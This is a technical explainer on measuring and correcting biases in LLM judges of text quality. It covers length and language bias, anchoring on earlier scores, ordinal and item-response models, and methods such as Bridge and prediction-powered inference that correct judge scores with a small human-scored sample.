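AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model. A correction introduced in 2024 uses a regression to predict the judge's preference partly from answer length, then removes the length term (*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, 2026). For example, a chatbot that wins 65% of its comparisons has a log-odds of 0.62. If the regression attributes 0.40 of that to longer answers, the corrected log-odds is 0.22, and the win rate falls to 55%.

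This correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate with long answers and brought its rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's, which are based on human votes. Polo and colleagues dispute its premise. They found that GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, also gave length less weight than people did. They argue that comparing individual answers is more reliable than comparing overall rankings.

Both findings could be right. Some chatbots may write long answers to every question, so removing the effect of length could improve the ranking of chatbots. On a single question, people may still prefer the longer answer because it covers more. Another 2024 analysis, which *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* also describes, concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, a length correction also removes some real differences in quality from the scores. The correction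 is therefore riskier when the scores should also measure thoroughness than when padding is the main concern.

### The language of the answer

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers in English. It used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 other languages. Seven judges, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language. A judge favours English if it is right more often when the correct answer is in English.

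When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer over the one in another language. When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse 32B still favoured the English answer for nearly every language, while M-Prometheus 14B nearly always favoured the non-English one. The language of the answers mattered more than the language of the question.

Familiarity, which may contribute to self-preference, explains only part of this effect. Zhou and colleagues measured how improbable each answer was under M-Prometheus and compared this with the model's choices between English and Chinese answers. The correlations were about −0.3 to −0.4, so familiarity accounted for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. A team that compares answers in different languages should therefore translate them into one language first, or check the judge against bilingual raters.

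### Earlier scores in the prompt

Some systems have a model revise its answer until a judge accepts it, and the judge's prompt may include the score from the previous round. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how this earlier score affects judges, using 20 fixed answers and eight judges on a 0-to-5 scale. They gave the judges a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4, regardless of the answer's quality.

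Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points with Claude as judge and by 14 with GPT-4.1. Scores for code reviews fell least, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

The prompt also included an attempt number and a statement that the answer was a revision, so the score alone may not have caused the whole drop. For GPT-4.1, including a failing score mattered more than its exact value. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

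Neither warning the judge to ignore this information nor asking it to reason first reduced the effect on scores. In a separate test on a company's classification data, showing the judge a wrong earlier label changed 10% of its correct judgments to that label. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt.

### Testing a feature

You can test whether a surface feature affects a judge by changing only that feature and measuring the change in score. For length, you could take about 100 outputs from the real task and write a padded version of each that adds no information. Someone should check that the padding hasn't introduced an error or made the text clearer. The judge then scores both versions in separate calls, with the same prompt and rubric. If the judge makes pairwise comparisons instead, it should compare the two versions in both orders.

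If the differences between paired scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average difference over 100 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 0.16 points. Scoring some unchanged outputs twice shows how much of the spread is random variation. Including some versions with useful new content also helps, because a judge whose scores are unaffected by padding should still score a more complete answer higher.

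The same method works for formatting, language or an earlier score, as long as length stays nearly constant. When *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests features other than length, it uses only pairs in which the worse answer is at most twice as long as the better one. An edited version of a text can usually stay much closer to the original's length.

If the judge is supposed to match human scores, people also need to score both the original and padded versions. If padding raises the judge's average score by 0.3 points and the human average by 0.1, the judge's bias toward padding is 0.2 points relative to people, or 0.3 points if padding should earn nothing.

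## Fitting an ordinal model to human and judge scores

Swapping two answers or padding one of them isolates a single bias in a judge. In ordinary scoring, several biases act at once, so a low score may reflect a combination of a weak text, a severe judge and that judge's bias against short answers. A regression model can estimate each of these effects from one table of scores, if the table has the right structure. The ordered logit is the standard choice for ordinal scores.

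### From latent quality to a score

Let φ be a text's position on the latent scale for one particular rater: the quality of the text plus whatever that rater's habits add or subtract. Each time the rater reads the text, the resulting impression is φ + ε, where ε is random error. The rater gives a score of at most k when this impression falls below the cutpoint c_k, which happens when ε is less than c_k − φ. If ε follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then

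P(score at most k) = logistic(c_k − φ), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Five scores need four cutpoints, and the probability of a single score is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. With cutpoints at −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, a text at 0.5 gets at most a 3 with probability logistic(0.5) = 0.62 and at most a 2 with probability logistic(−1) = 0.27. It therefore gets exactly 3 with probability 0.35. For a judge one unit more severe, the same text sits at −0.5:

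| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rater | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 3.15 |
| Judge one unit more severe | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 2.55 |

One unit of severity multiplies the odds of a score at or below any cutpoint by e, about 2.7. Its effect on the average score is much less regular:

| Latent quality of the text | Reference rater's mean | Severe judge's mean | Gap |
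|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.74 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.15 | 2.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 4.47 | 4.01 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 4.90 | 4.76 | 0.14 |

The judge is equally severe towards all four texts, but the gap between human and judge scores shrinks towards the ends of the scale because no score can go below 1 or above 5. Adding the average raw gap back to every judge score would overcorrect the best texts. A raw comparison could also make the judge seem to favour one system. For example, if one system's texts have a latent quality of 5 and another's have 0.5, the judge lowers the first system's scores by 0.14 points and the second's by 0.60, although it is equally severe towards both.

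The estimated cutpoints also show how far apart the scores lie. In a simulated example on a ten-point scale, Dubois and colleagues found distances of 0.6 to 1.8 between neighbouring cutpoints, so one extra point could require three times as much improvement in one part of the scale as in another. (Their list contains ten cutpoints, although ten scores need only nine.)

### Building up the model

*Skewed Score*, by Dubois and colleagues, sets out these models, adding terms to φ one at a time. All of its examples use simulated data, so they show what each term can reveal but are not evidence about real judges. The models are Bayesian, so each coefficient starts with a prior, a range of values considered plausible in advance, and the scores narrow that range to a credible interval. The open-source package HiBayES fits all of the models.

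The simplest version has only a term for the rater:

φ = intercept + rater

One expert and one judge score the same 100 responses. The model codes the judge as +1 and the expert as −1, so the gap between them (judge minus expert) is twice the rater coefficient. In the simulated data, the whole credible interval for the gap lies below zero, so the judge is more severe. A real gap can still be too small to matter, and Dubois and colleagues suggest treating a rater coefficient between −0.18 and 0.18 as negligible. Because the coefficient is only half the gap, it is safer to apply this range to the gap itself. With the cutpoints above, a gap of 0.18 is worth about 0.11 points in the middle of the scale.

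The next term records which system wrote the response. The 100 responses now come from two systems that each answered the same 50 questions, and a single fit estimates both the judge's severity and the difference between the systems:

φ = intercept + rater + system

This version assumes that the judge is equally severe towards both systems. Self-preference violates that assumption, so the model needs an interaction, a separate adjustment for each combination of rater and system. If people place system A 0.6 units above system B and a judge from A's family places it 1.0 above, the extra 0.4 may be self-preference. Dubois and colleagues estimate one free coefficient for every combination, in addition to the rater and system terms. Many different sets of these coefficients produce exactly the same φ, so the choice among them depends only on the priors. A single interaction coefficient is therefore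 hard to interpret, but the difference between the two gaps, 1.0 − 0.6, is the same in every set.

Answer length may also explain that difference. If system A writes longer answers and the judge values length more than people do, A will gain even if the judge has no preference for its own family. Adding a length slope for each rater separates the two explanations, as long as the systems' answers overlap in length. The judge's slope minus the human slope is its length bias relative to people, the same kind of quantity that Polo and colleagues estimated with Bridge. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the slope on pairwise comparisons, where the predictor is the difference in length between the two answers and a position term can be added to the same model. Their model also has a separate coefficient for each pair of systems, so it can detect a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats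 A, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out.

Question effects capture differences in difficulty between questions, and an interaction between rater and question shows whether a judge is unusually harsh on one of them. In the simulated example, each of two systems answers four questions 25 times. One question is easy and another is hard, but the interactions are close to zero.

With many raters, separate estimates are unreliable for those who scored only a few texts. Partial pooling treats each rater's effect as a draw from a distribution, with one mean and standard deviation for people and another for judges. Suppose the judges' effects have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and one judge's scores alone give an estimate of −1.5 with a standard error of 0.6. That estimate gets a weight of 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31, and the pooled estimate is −0.81. If the judge had scored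 enough texts to reduce the standard error to 0.1, the weight would be 0.94 and the pooled estimate −1.44.

Pooling gives a direct estimate of the difference between people and judges as groups, but the simulated example has only three raters in each group. That is too few to estimate a group's spread well, so the prior matters a great deal. Three judges picked for convenience are also not a random sample of language models, so their average may not describe other models.

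### Is low agreement noise or a steady shift?

Low agreement can mean that raters score erratically or that they differ by a stable amount. To tell which, Dubois and colleagues simulate new scores from the fitted model and compute Krippendorff's alpha on them. They then subtract each rater's estimated effect from φ and repeat the simulation. In their example, alpha starts below zero and rises substantially after the rater effects are removed, so most of the disagreement came from a steady difference in severity. If alpha had stayed low, the cause would have been random error or disagreement about particular texts, and shifting a judge's scores would not have helped.

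The simulation shows that a large difference in severity can have little effect on how often two raters give a text the same score. Two raters with identical severity and cutpoints would agree exactly on the text at 0.5 only 25% of the time, because each makes random errors. If one of them were a unit more severe, they would still agree 23% of the time.

The equation Dubois and colleagues use for this step has terms for raters, systems and questions but none for individual responses. If one of a system's 25 answers to a question is unusually good, every rater may score it highly, but the simulation treats those scores as unrelated, so it can understate how well the raters would agree. Adding a quality term for each response solves this.

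### Severity, cutpoints and discrimination

A rater effect in the ordered logit shifts all of that rater's cutpoints by the same amount. The many-facet Rasch model, which examiners have used for decades, makes the same restriction with a slightly different formula. Cong and colleagues write it as

ln [P(score k + 1) / P(score k)] = quality − rater severity − criterion severity − threshold k

This formula compares two adjacent scores, whereas the ordered logit compares all scores up to a cutpoint with all scores above it. If we use the example's cutpoints as thresholds, the text at 0.5 gets a mean of 3.16, almost the same as before, but the probability of a 3 rises from 0.35 to 0.48. Severities estimated with one formula therefore can't be used in the other.

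Neither version can represent scale compression, because a compressed judge's low cutpoints move down while its high ones move up. One remedy is to give each rater a separate set of cutpoints. Another is to give each rater a discrimination, a number that says how strongly the scores respond to quality:

P(score at least k) = logistic(discrimination × (quality − cutpoint))

A model with separate cutpoints and discriminations is called a graded response model. The two kinds of parameter can look alike in average scores. In the table below, one judge's cutpoints lie twice as far from the centre of the scale as the reference rater's, and another judge has the reference cutpoints but half the discrimination:

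| | Mean, weak text (−3) | Mean, middling text (0.25) | Mean, strong text (3.5) | Middling text scored 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rater | 1.37 | 3.00 | 4.63 | 19% |
| Stretched cutpoints | 1.93 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 2% |
| Half the discrimination | 1.78 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 49% |

Both judges score weak texts too high and strong texts too low on average, and a model with only severity parameters would miss both problems. The judge with stretched cutpoints avoids extreme scores, which is true compression, and rescaling could undo much of it. The judge with low discrimination gives extreme scores too often, and its scores contain less information about the texts, which rescaling can't restore. Telling the two apart requires the full distribution of scores, not just the averages.

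More flexible models need more parameters for each judge. On a five-point scale, a judge has one parameter (a severity), four (the cutpoints) or five (the cutpoints and a discrimination), depending on the model. The older Dawid-Skene method needs 20, because it ignores the order of the scores and estimates how often a judge gives each score for each true category.

Psychometricians disagree about whether to add discriminations. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses a many-facet model for ratings of hateful comments, follows the Rasch tradition, in which the data must fit the model. Poor fit is treated as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than a reason to make the model more flexible. One argument for this view is that quality should mean the same thing whichever rater measures it. If discriminations differ, a severe judge with high discrimination may be harsher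 than another rater on weak texts but more generous on strong ones, so severity no longer has a single value. Reducing the weight of an uninformative judge is usually sensible when ranking outputs, but in exam marking, a judge that fits badly should be investigated before its scores count.

### What the models have found

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses a graded response model to combine the scores of several judges without human labels. It alternates between estimating each text's quality and estimating each judge's cutpoints and discrimination, until the estimates converge. A judge's weight grows with the square of its discrimination, so one that scores at random has almost no influence. *AGORA* also estimates how strongly the criteria are related, so it can use a summary's coherence scores to help estimate its relevance.

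Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from a set of ten and measured the rank correlation between their combined scores and human ratings:

| Method | SummEval (summaries) | Topical-Chat (dialogue) | WMT22 (translation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.543 | 0.703 | 0.434 |
| Separate cutpoints | 0.551 | 0.703 | 0.435 |
| Separate cutpoints and discriminations | 0.564 | 0.718 | 0.439 |
| Full AGORA | 0.568 | 0.729 | 0.439 |

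The gains are consistent but small. On SummEval, dropping the judge that agreed least with the others and averaging the remaining four reached 0.562, so this much simpler method achieved about three-quarters of the improvement. Separate cutpoints helped least, partly because every judge scored every text. A severe judge therefore lowered all the averages equally and didn't change their order. Severity matters more when different raters score different texts.

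AGORA outperformed the mean with little data, reaching 0.545 against 0.518 on samples of 50 SummEval summaries. Ahn proves that this advantage grows as judges differ more in reliability, and simulations show the same pattern, but both the proof and the simulations assume that the judges' errors are independent.

These models can also test whether the same texts are hard for humans and judges to score. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to scores from SummEval's eight human raters and another to scores from 17 open-weight judges with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. They defined hardness as the average distance between the actual scores and those the Rasch model predicted. The two models' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but hardness on individual criteria correlated at only 0.09. A team with limited human time could use such results to assign people the ratings where judges are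 least predictable, such as those for factual consistency.

The human fit also shows that a model can pass its usual checks while combining incompatible raters. Its errors averaged close to zero and had about the expected spread, and its reliability was 0.86. Yet the eight raters were three experts and five crowdworkers, and Narayanan showed that the two groups' average ratings hardly correlate. With the seven judges that have at least 7 billion parameters, the correlation in quality was 0.41 when Cong and colleagues used all eight people and 0.69 when they used only the experts.

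*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applied a graded response model to seven judges, treating four versions of the prompt as four raters. It fitted the model to each judge separately and compared the resulting quality estimates with human scores. For the coherence of summaries, estimated quality rose steadily with the human score for every judge, so the judges seemed to measure something similar to what humans measured, but on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose. Stretching or shifting the scale alone can't correct this, because the judges may be scoring a different property.

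Image scoring had some of the highest reliabilities in that study, between 0.80 and 0.96, even though its correlations with human scores approached zero. High reliability meant that scores from a judge's four prompt versions gave precise estimates of what that judge treated as quality.

The least convincing application comes from Katoch and colleagues, who combined pairwise verdicts and ordinal scores from MT-Bench in one model. The model estimates the same latent abilities from both kinds of data, and a setting controls how much each kind counts. Correcting for position, length and family preference changed the order of about one pair of systems in ten. They report a length effect of 0.163 with an interval from 0.058 to 0.268, which is clear evidence that longer answers won more often than the estimated abilities implied. They also call position bias confirmed, but its interval, −0.253 to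 0.076, includes zero. They estimate the judge's preference for its own family at 0.411 but give no interval. The direction of the correction is also puzzling. Removing a judge's preference for its own family should lower that family's estimated ability, but they report that systems affiliated with the judge's provider received the largest upward corrections.

A deeper problem is that the family effect cannot be distinguished from quality in these scores. The paper describes its data as GPT-4's judgments, and with a single judge, a preference for OpenAI's systems raises their results exactly as higher quality would. Any split between the two comes from the priors or penalties built into the estimation.

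### What the data must contain

The raters need to score some of the same texts. If people score only system A and a judge scores only system B, a low average for B could mean a weak system or a severe judge, and more scores of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations. The overlap can be indirect. If a person and one judge score some of the same texts, and that judge and a second judge both score others, the model can compare the person with the second judge, though less precisely. Simulations by Katoch and colleagues with 30 systems suggest that correction helps most when the schedule of comparisons is uneven. In those designs, rankings based on plain averages stopped improving well short of the true ranking, even with more data.

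The texts scored by both people and the judge should cover the middle of the scale as well as its ends. In the worked example, if a person and a judge each score 100 texts near 0.5 once, the judge's relative severity can be estimated to about ±0.5 units, or 0.3 points. A text at 5 provides less than a quarter as much information, because both raters will nearly always give it a 5.

Even with complete overlap, the latent scale has no natural zero. Adding 1 to the quality of every text and 1 to the severity of every rater leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model needs an arbitrary anchor. Cong and colleagues set the average severity to zero within each fit, so their separate human and judge models can't show whether judges are more severe than people. Dubois and colleagues use priors that hold the first cutpoint close to −4. To compare judges with people, it is usually most useful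 to fit all raters together and set the average human severity to zero.

For the same reason, a panel's scores alone can't reveal a bias that all its judges share. If five judges all overrate confident prose by half a unit, a model fitted to their scores will attribute the extra half unit to quality, because the judges don't disagree about it. AGORA has this problem too, as Ahn acknowledges, and can make it worse. When three of five judges share a bias, AGORA estimates high discrimination for them because they agree, which shifts weight to them from the two judges that don't share it.

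Human scores solve this only if the model treats them as the standard. If it treats people and judges as interchangeable, the larger group defines quality, as the eleven judges probably did in Sunkavalli's comparison of halo. The model should include terms for how judges as a group differ from people, such as an interaction between rater type and length, so that biases the judges share appear as differences from the human standard.

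### Checking the fit

Simulating scores from the fitted model shows whether it reproduces each rater's actual use of the scale. If the model predicts that a judge will score 15% of texts as 5, but the judge does so for only 4%, a single severity is too simple and the judge needs separate cutpoints. Some cutpoints may be impossible to estimate from the data. If a judge only ever gives scores of 3, 4 or 5, its scores don't show where its boundary between 1 and 2 lies, so any value the software reports for that boundary comes from the prior.

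Rasch analysts also check whether the thresholds are in order. If the threshold between 2 and 3 is higher than the one between 3 and 4, then 3 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, and raters may not be treating it as a real step. *Rating the Raters* makes this check. Cong and colleagues forced their thresholds to be in order, which makes the model easier to fit but rules out the check.

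Infit and outfit are the standard measures of fit for individual raters. Both divide each error by its expected size under the model and average the squares, so the ideal value is 1. Outfit counts all scores equally and reacts strongly to a few surprising ones, while infit gives more weight to scores that are hard to predict from the model. Values above 1.5 suggest an erratic rater, and values below 0.5 suggest one that is too predictable, perhaps because it gives nearly every text the same score. Cong and colleagues' main results hardly changed when they excluded raters outside this range.

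Both measures assess one rater at a time, so they can miss errors that several scores share. Most of these models assume that the remaining errors are independent after accounting for quality and the rater. Halo violates this assumption within a rater, because a judge's overall impression of a text affects its scores on different criteria. The model then treats a judge's scores on five criteria as five pieces of evidence when they may amount to little more than one, which makes its intervals too narrow. Sunkavalli's measure of halo, the correlation of a judge's errors across criteria, can be used to check for this problem. Adding a term for each combination of judge and text can then account for the overall impression.

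Judges built on the same model, or trained on similar data, may share errors. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent judges. Ahn tested AGORA on panels with two judges from the same family and found that it still beat the mean in 96% of them. But shared errors affect the mean too, so the test doesn't show that AGORA's estimates or their intervals are right. Two more direct checks are to correlate the errors of each pair of judges and to refit the model with only one judge from each family.

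Repeated calls to the same judge are the most extreme case. At temperature zero, ten calls may return the same score ten times, and changing the random seed does not help, as Cong and colleagues note. Counting those copies as ten raters makes the standard errors about three times too small. Even at higher temperatures, all the calls share the judge's tendency to score that text higher or lower than other raters do. The model should therefore include a judge-by-text term to separate this tendency from variation between calls.

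Nesting also shows when further repetition is pointless. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that tracks uncertainty during a test and ends the test once the uncertainty is small enough. For scores from 0 to 10, it uses a hierarchical ordered logit, with repeated attempts grouped under each task. In trials on writing tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut 57 to 92% of 2,000 planned attempts and changed the average score, on a scale of 0 to 1, by about 0.001. However, this stopping rule depends only on precision, so a consistently severe judge would satisfy it quickly.

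### Can ordinary averages do the job?

Syiem and Velloso say researchers have argued for nearly a century about treating ordinal scores as numbers. The strongest argument against it is that averages can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose half of system A's texts have a latent quality of 0 and half have 7, while all of system B's have 3. A's average latent quality is higher, at 3.5, but with the cutpoints from the worked example its average score is 3.92 and B's is 4.47, because quality far above the top cutpoint adds almost nothing to the score.

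A rank-based test doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, often used when two raters score the same texts, subtracts one score from the other and then ranks the differences, so it assumes that a drop from 5 to 4 can be compared with a drop from 2 to 1. Syiem and Velloso counted 61 uses of it on ordinal data in their sample of 94 papers and recommend ordered regression instead.

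Latent quality is hard to estimate near the top of the scale, though, because scores barely distinguish the texts there. Texts at 5 and at 7 have average scores of 4.90 and 4.99. If A's good texts were really at 5, its average quality would be 2.5, which is below B's. The claim that A is better therefore depends on the assumed logistic curve in the range where the data are least informative. A decision may not need either average. If a text must score at least 4 to be usable, A succeeds 63% of the time and B 88%, and the ordered logit gives those probabilities directly.

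Linear and ordinal models often agree in practice. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,832 ratings of television captions by 216 viewers, most of them deaf or hard of hearing. They used a linear model for the seven-point scores, then refitted their main models as ordinal regressions and found the results "generally unchanged". Delay, for example, lowered the average rating from 5.09 to 3.66 for broadcast captions and from 5.20 to 4.81 for automatic captions, a difference too large to depend on the spacing of the scores.

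The one reported exception was a three-way interaction between hearing status, caption source and delay, whose p-value fell from 0.056 in the linear model to 0.018 in the ordinal one. Neither value is strong evidence. But the choice of model is most likely to matter for interactions, because an interaction compares the sizes of gaps, and those sizes depend on the spacing between scale points. In the worked example, a linear model would show the severe judge favouring the stronger system by 0.46 points, while the ordered logit would show no favouritism. Both descriptions are accurate. The linear result is relevant if someone will act on the average scores, and the ordered logit result if the question is whether the judge has a preference.

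A linear model is therefore a reasonable start for comparing average scores that are not near the ends of the scale, when all raters score the same texts. Testing for self-preference, length bias or any other interaction requires an ordinal model as well, as does analysing scores that cluster near the top of the scale, which judges' scores often do. Fitting both models takes minutes once the scores exist. If their results disagree, plotting each model's predicted scores against the actual ones usually shows which part of the scale causes the difference.

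## Correcting judge scores with a small human sample

A team that has both people and a judge score a few dozen or a few hundred texts can use this anchor set to correct the judge's scores on all its other texts. An accurate average is much easier to get than an accurate score for a single text, because the judge's errors on single texts partly cancel out. The correction therefore works better for comparing two chatbots' average scores than for deciding whether a student's essay passed.

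### Correcting individual scores

The simplest correction is a mean offset. If, on average, the judge scores the anchors 0.4 points lower than people do, the team adds 0.4 to every judge score. Linear equating maps judge scores to human scores with a straight line, so it can also stretch a compressed scale. Equipercentile mapping matches percentile ranks, so a judge score at the 60th percentile of judge scores becomes the human score at the 60th percentile of human scores.

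Sunkavalli tried all three on the ENEM practice essays. Each of 200 trials drew 100 anchors at random and measured the remaining error on 400 other essays. The last two columns are for Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000:

| Correction | Typical error, all judges (points) | Essays wrongly failed | Essays wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
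| Linear equating | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile mapping | 178 | 14% | 14% |

These errors are large. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced an error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and equipercentile mapping did hardly any better.

The judges' low correlation with the human scores is enough to explain the poor result of equipercentile mapping, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. The mapping gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones. If the two sets of scores correlate at r, the typical error is then the standard deviation times √(2(1 − r)). The judges' average correlation was 0.515, which gives an error of 177 points even with unlimited anchors. A regression line, which pulls every score towards the average, has an error of the standard deviation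 times √(1 − r²), or 154 points. That matches the result for linear equating, so Sunkavalli's line was apparently a regression. Classical linear equating, which matches the human mean and spread, would also have an error of about 177 points.

Regression gives the best guess for each essay, but the corrected scores have only about half the spread of the human scores, so very few essays get an extreme score. Equipercentile mapping reproduces the overall distribution better. It wrongly failed as many essays as it wrongly passed, so its pass rate was correct, whereas the offset's pass rate was six percentage points too high.

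No method made the judge reliable enough to decide who passes. After the offset correction, the judge's scores still put 26% of all essays on the wrong side of the pass mark, though errors in the practice websites' own scores account for some of these. Sunkavalli also checked one set of American essays against a trained person's scores. The uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays (median 66%), while a second trained person wrongly failed 4%.

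More anchors wouldn't have helped much. The typical error after an offset correction was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These errors fit a formula in which the error with n anchors is √(1 + 1/n) times the error with unlimited anchors. Extra anchors make the offset more precise, but they can't correct the judge's errors on individual essays.

### Bridge: predicting the human score

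Bridge, the model that Polo and colleagues used to study length, can also correct individual scores. It uses the probability the judge assigns to each score to estimate the probability that a human would give each score.

The team first collects the probability that the judge gives each score. For judges that reasoned before scoring, Polo and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 calls per text. They also added a small constant, such as 0.01, to every probability so that none was zero.

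The next step is to estimate each text's latent score for the judge. Suppose a judge gives a text the scores 1 to 5 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The log-odds of a score of at most 1 are then −2.94. Bridge fixes the judge's first cutpoint at 0, so the text's latent score is 2.94. Repeating the calculation for scores of at most 2, 3 and 4 gives the remaining cutpoints, 1.21, 2.33 and 4.33. All texts must share the same cutpoints, so the software searches for the cutpoints and latent scores that best reproduce the probabilities for all texts. With the cutpoints above, a text with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.45 and 0.35 would have a higher latent score, about 3.8.

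Finally, Bridge fits an ordered logit to the human scores on the anchors, with the judge's latent score as the predictor. The fit gives the human cutpoints and a slope, which correct for differences in severity and in how strongly the scores respond to quality. If the slope is 1 and the human cutpoints are half a unit lower than the judge's, the first text's expected score rises from 3.65 to 3.92.

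Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 human labels, using ten random samples of each size. Averaged over six judges, Bridge predicted human scores more accurately than the judges' raw probabilities on both BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that scores given a 30% probability occurred closer to 30% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression on the raw probabilities also beat the uncorrected judges. Bridge clearly outperformed this regression on BigGen Bench, perhaps because its assumptions about order help when labels are scarce. Putting up to 80 human-scored examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt helped much less than using the same examples to fit Bridge, though that comparison used only one random sample.

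The last step can include features such as length as covariates, and a significance test then shows whether the judge weighs a feature differently from people. These tests need far more labels than the basic correction. When Polo and colleagues refitted the model on a random quarter of the BigGen Bench data, about 700 responses, they detected only 23% of the differences that were significant in the full data. With half the data, they detected 60%.

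Related features are also hard to separate. In one experiment, Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers. The estimated effect of headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the effect of lists fell further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The judge may have started to penalise lists, or the statistical model may have assigned lists part of the penalty for headers. Covariates also improved predictions, but by less than the basic correction did.

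Bridge assumes that features shift the judge's latent score in a straight line. To see what happens when they don't, Polo and colleagues simulated judges with an added squared term:

| Weight of the squared term | Error in predicted probabilities (points) | Error in feature effects (true value 1) | Error in slope (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
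| 1 | 7.7 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 0.35 | 24.96 |

The predictions and feature effects remain fairly accurate, but the slope quickly becomes meaningless, so it is poor evidence about scale compression. The simulation doesn't cover the more likely problem of a model that completely omits a feature affecting the judge.

### Correcting an average

An average can be corrected without modelling the judge at all. For any collection of texts,

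average human score = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score)

The judge can score every text, which gives the first term. The anchors give an estimate of the second term. Angelopoulos and colleagues named this method prediction-powered inference in 2023.

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 texts with a mean of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.9. On 100 separate anchors, it scores 0.40 below people on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The corrected average is 3.10 + 0.40 = 3.50. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

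standard error = √(0.9² / 2,000 + 0.8² / 100) = √(0.0004 + 0.0064) = 0.082

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.16. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the 100 human scores alone would give a margin of 0.20. Reaching 0.16 without the judge would take 147 human scores, so adding the judge's scores reduces the margin as much as adding 47 human scores would.

Adding 0.40 to each of the 2,000 judge scores and averaging them gives the same 3.50. But treating the corrected scores as real data gives a margin of error of 0.04, a quarter of the correct one, because it ignores the uncertainty in the 0.40 correction. The anchors contribute 94% of the estimate's variance, so scoring another 10,000 texts with the judge would barely narrow the interval.

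The method can also do worse than people alone. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.1, the margin would be 0.22. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

human average on anchors + λ × (judge average on all texts − judge average on anchors)

Setting λ = 0 uses only the human scores, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value of λ that minimises the variance. In the example, the three standard deviations imply a correlation of 0.65 between judge and human scores. The best λ is 0.69, which reduces the margin to 0.15.

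Even with unlimited judge scores, the tuned method can reduce the variance by at most the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.65 allows a reduction of 42%. The best judge on the ENEM essays had a correlation of 0.56, so it could reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average by at most 31%.

Gains in practice are similar. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled queries alone would give. Those verdicts cost $946, but verdicts on 3,000 queries gave nearly the same result and would have cost about $47.

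### Shares above a cutoff

Prediction-powered inference can also estimate the share of texts that score at least k, which doesn't require treating the steps between scores as equal, as an average does. The team replaces each score with 1 if it is at least k and 0 if it isn't, then applies the same formula. Repeating this for every k gives the whole corrected distribution of scores.

Suppose that 4 is the score at which a text is good enough to use, and that the judge gives at least a 4 to 36% of the 2,000 texts. The 100 anchors divide as follows:

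| | Judge gives 4 or 5 | Judge gives 3 or less | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People give 4 or 5 | 30 | 22 | 52 |
| People give 3 or less | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

People pass 17 more anchors than the judge, so the corrected share is 36% + 17% = 53%. The margin is 10 points, the same as for the human scores alone, because reducing each score to pass or fail discards the information that made the judge useful for the average. The tuned version, with λ = 0.49, recovers a little of that information and has a margin of 9 points.

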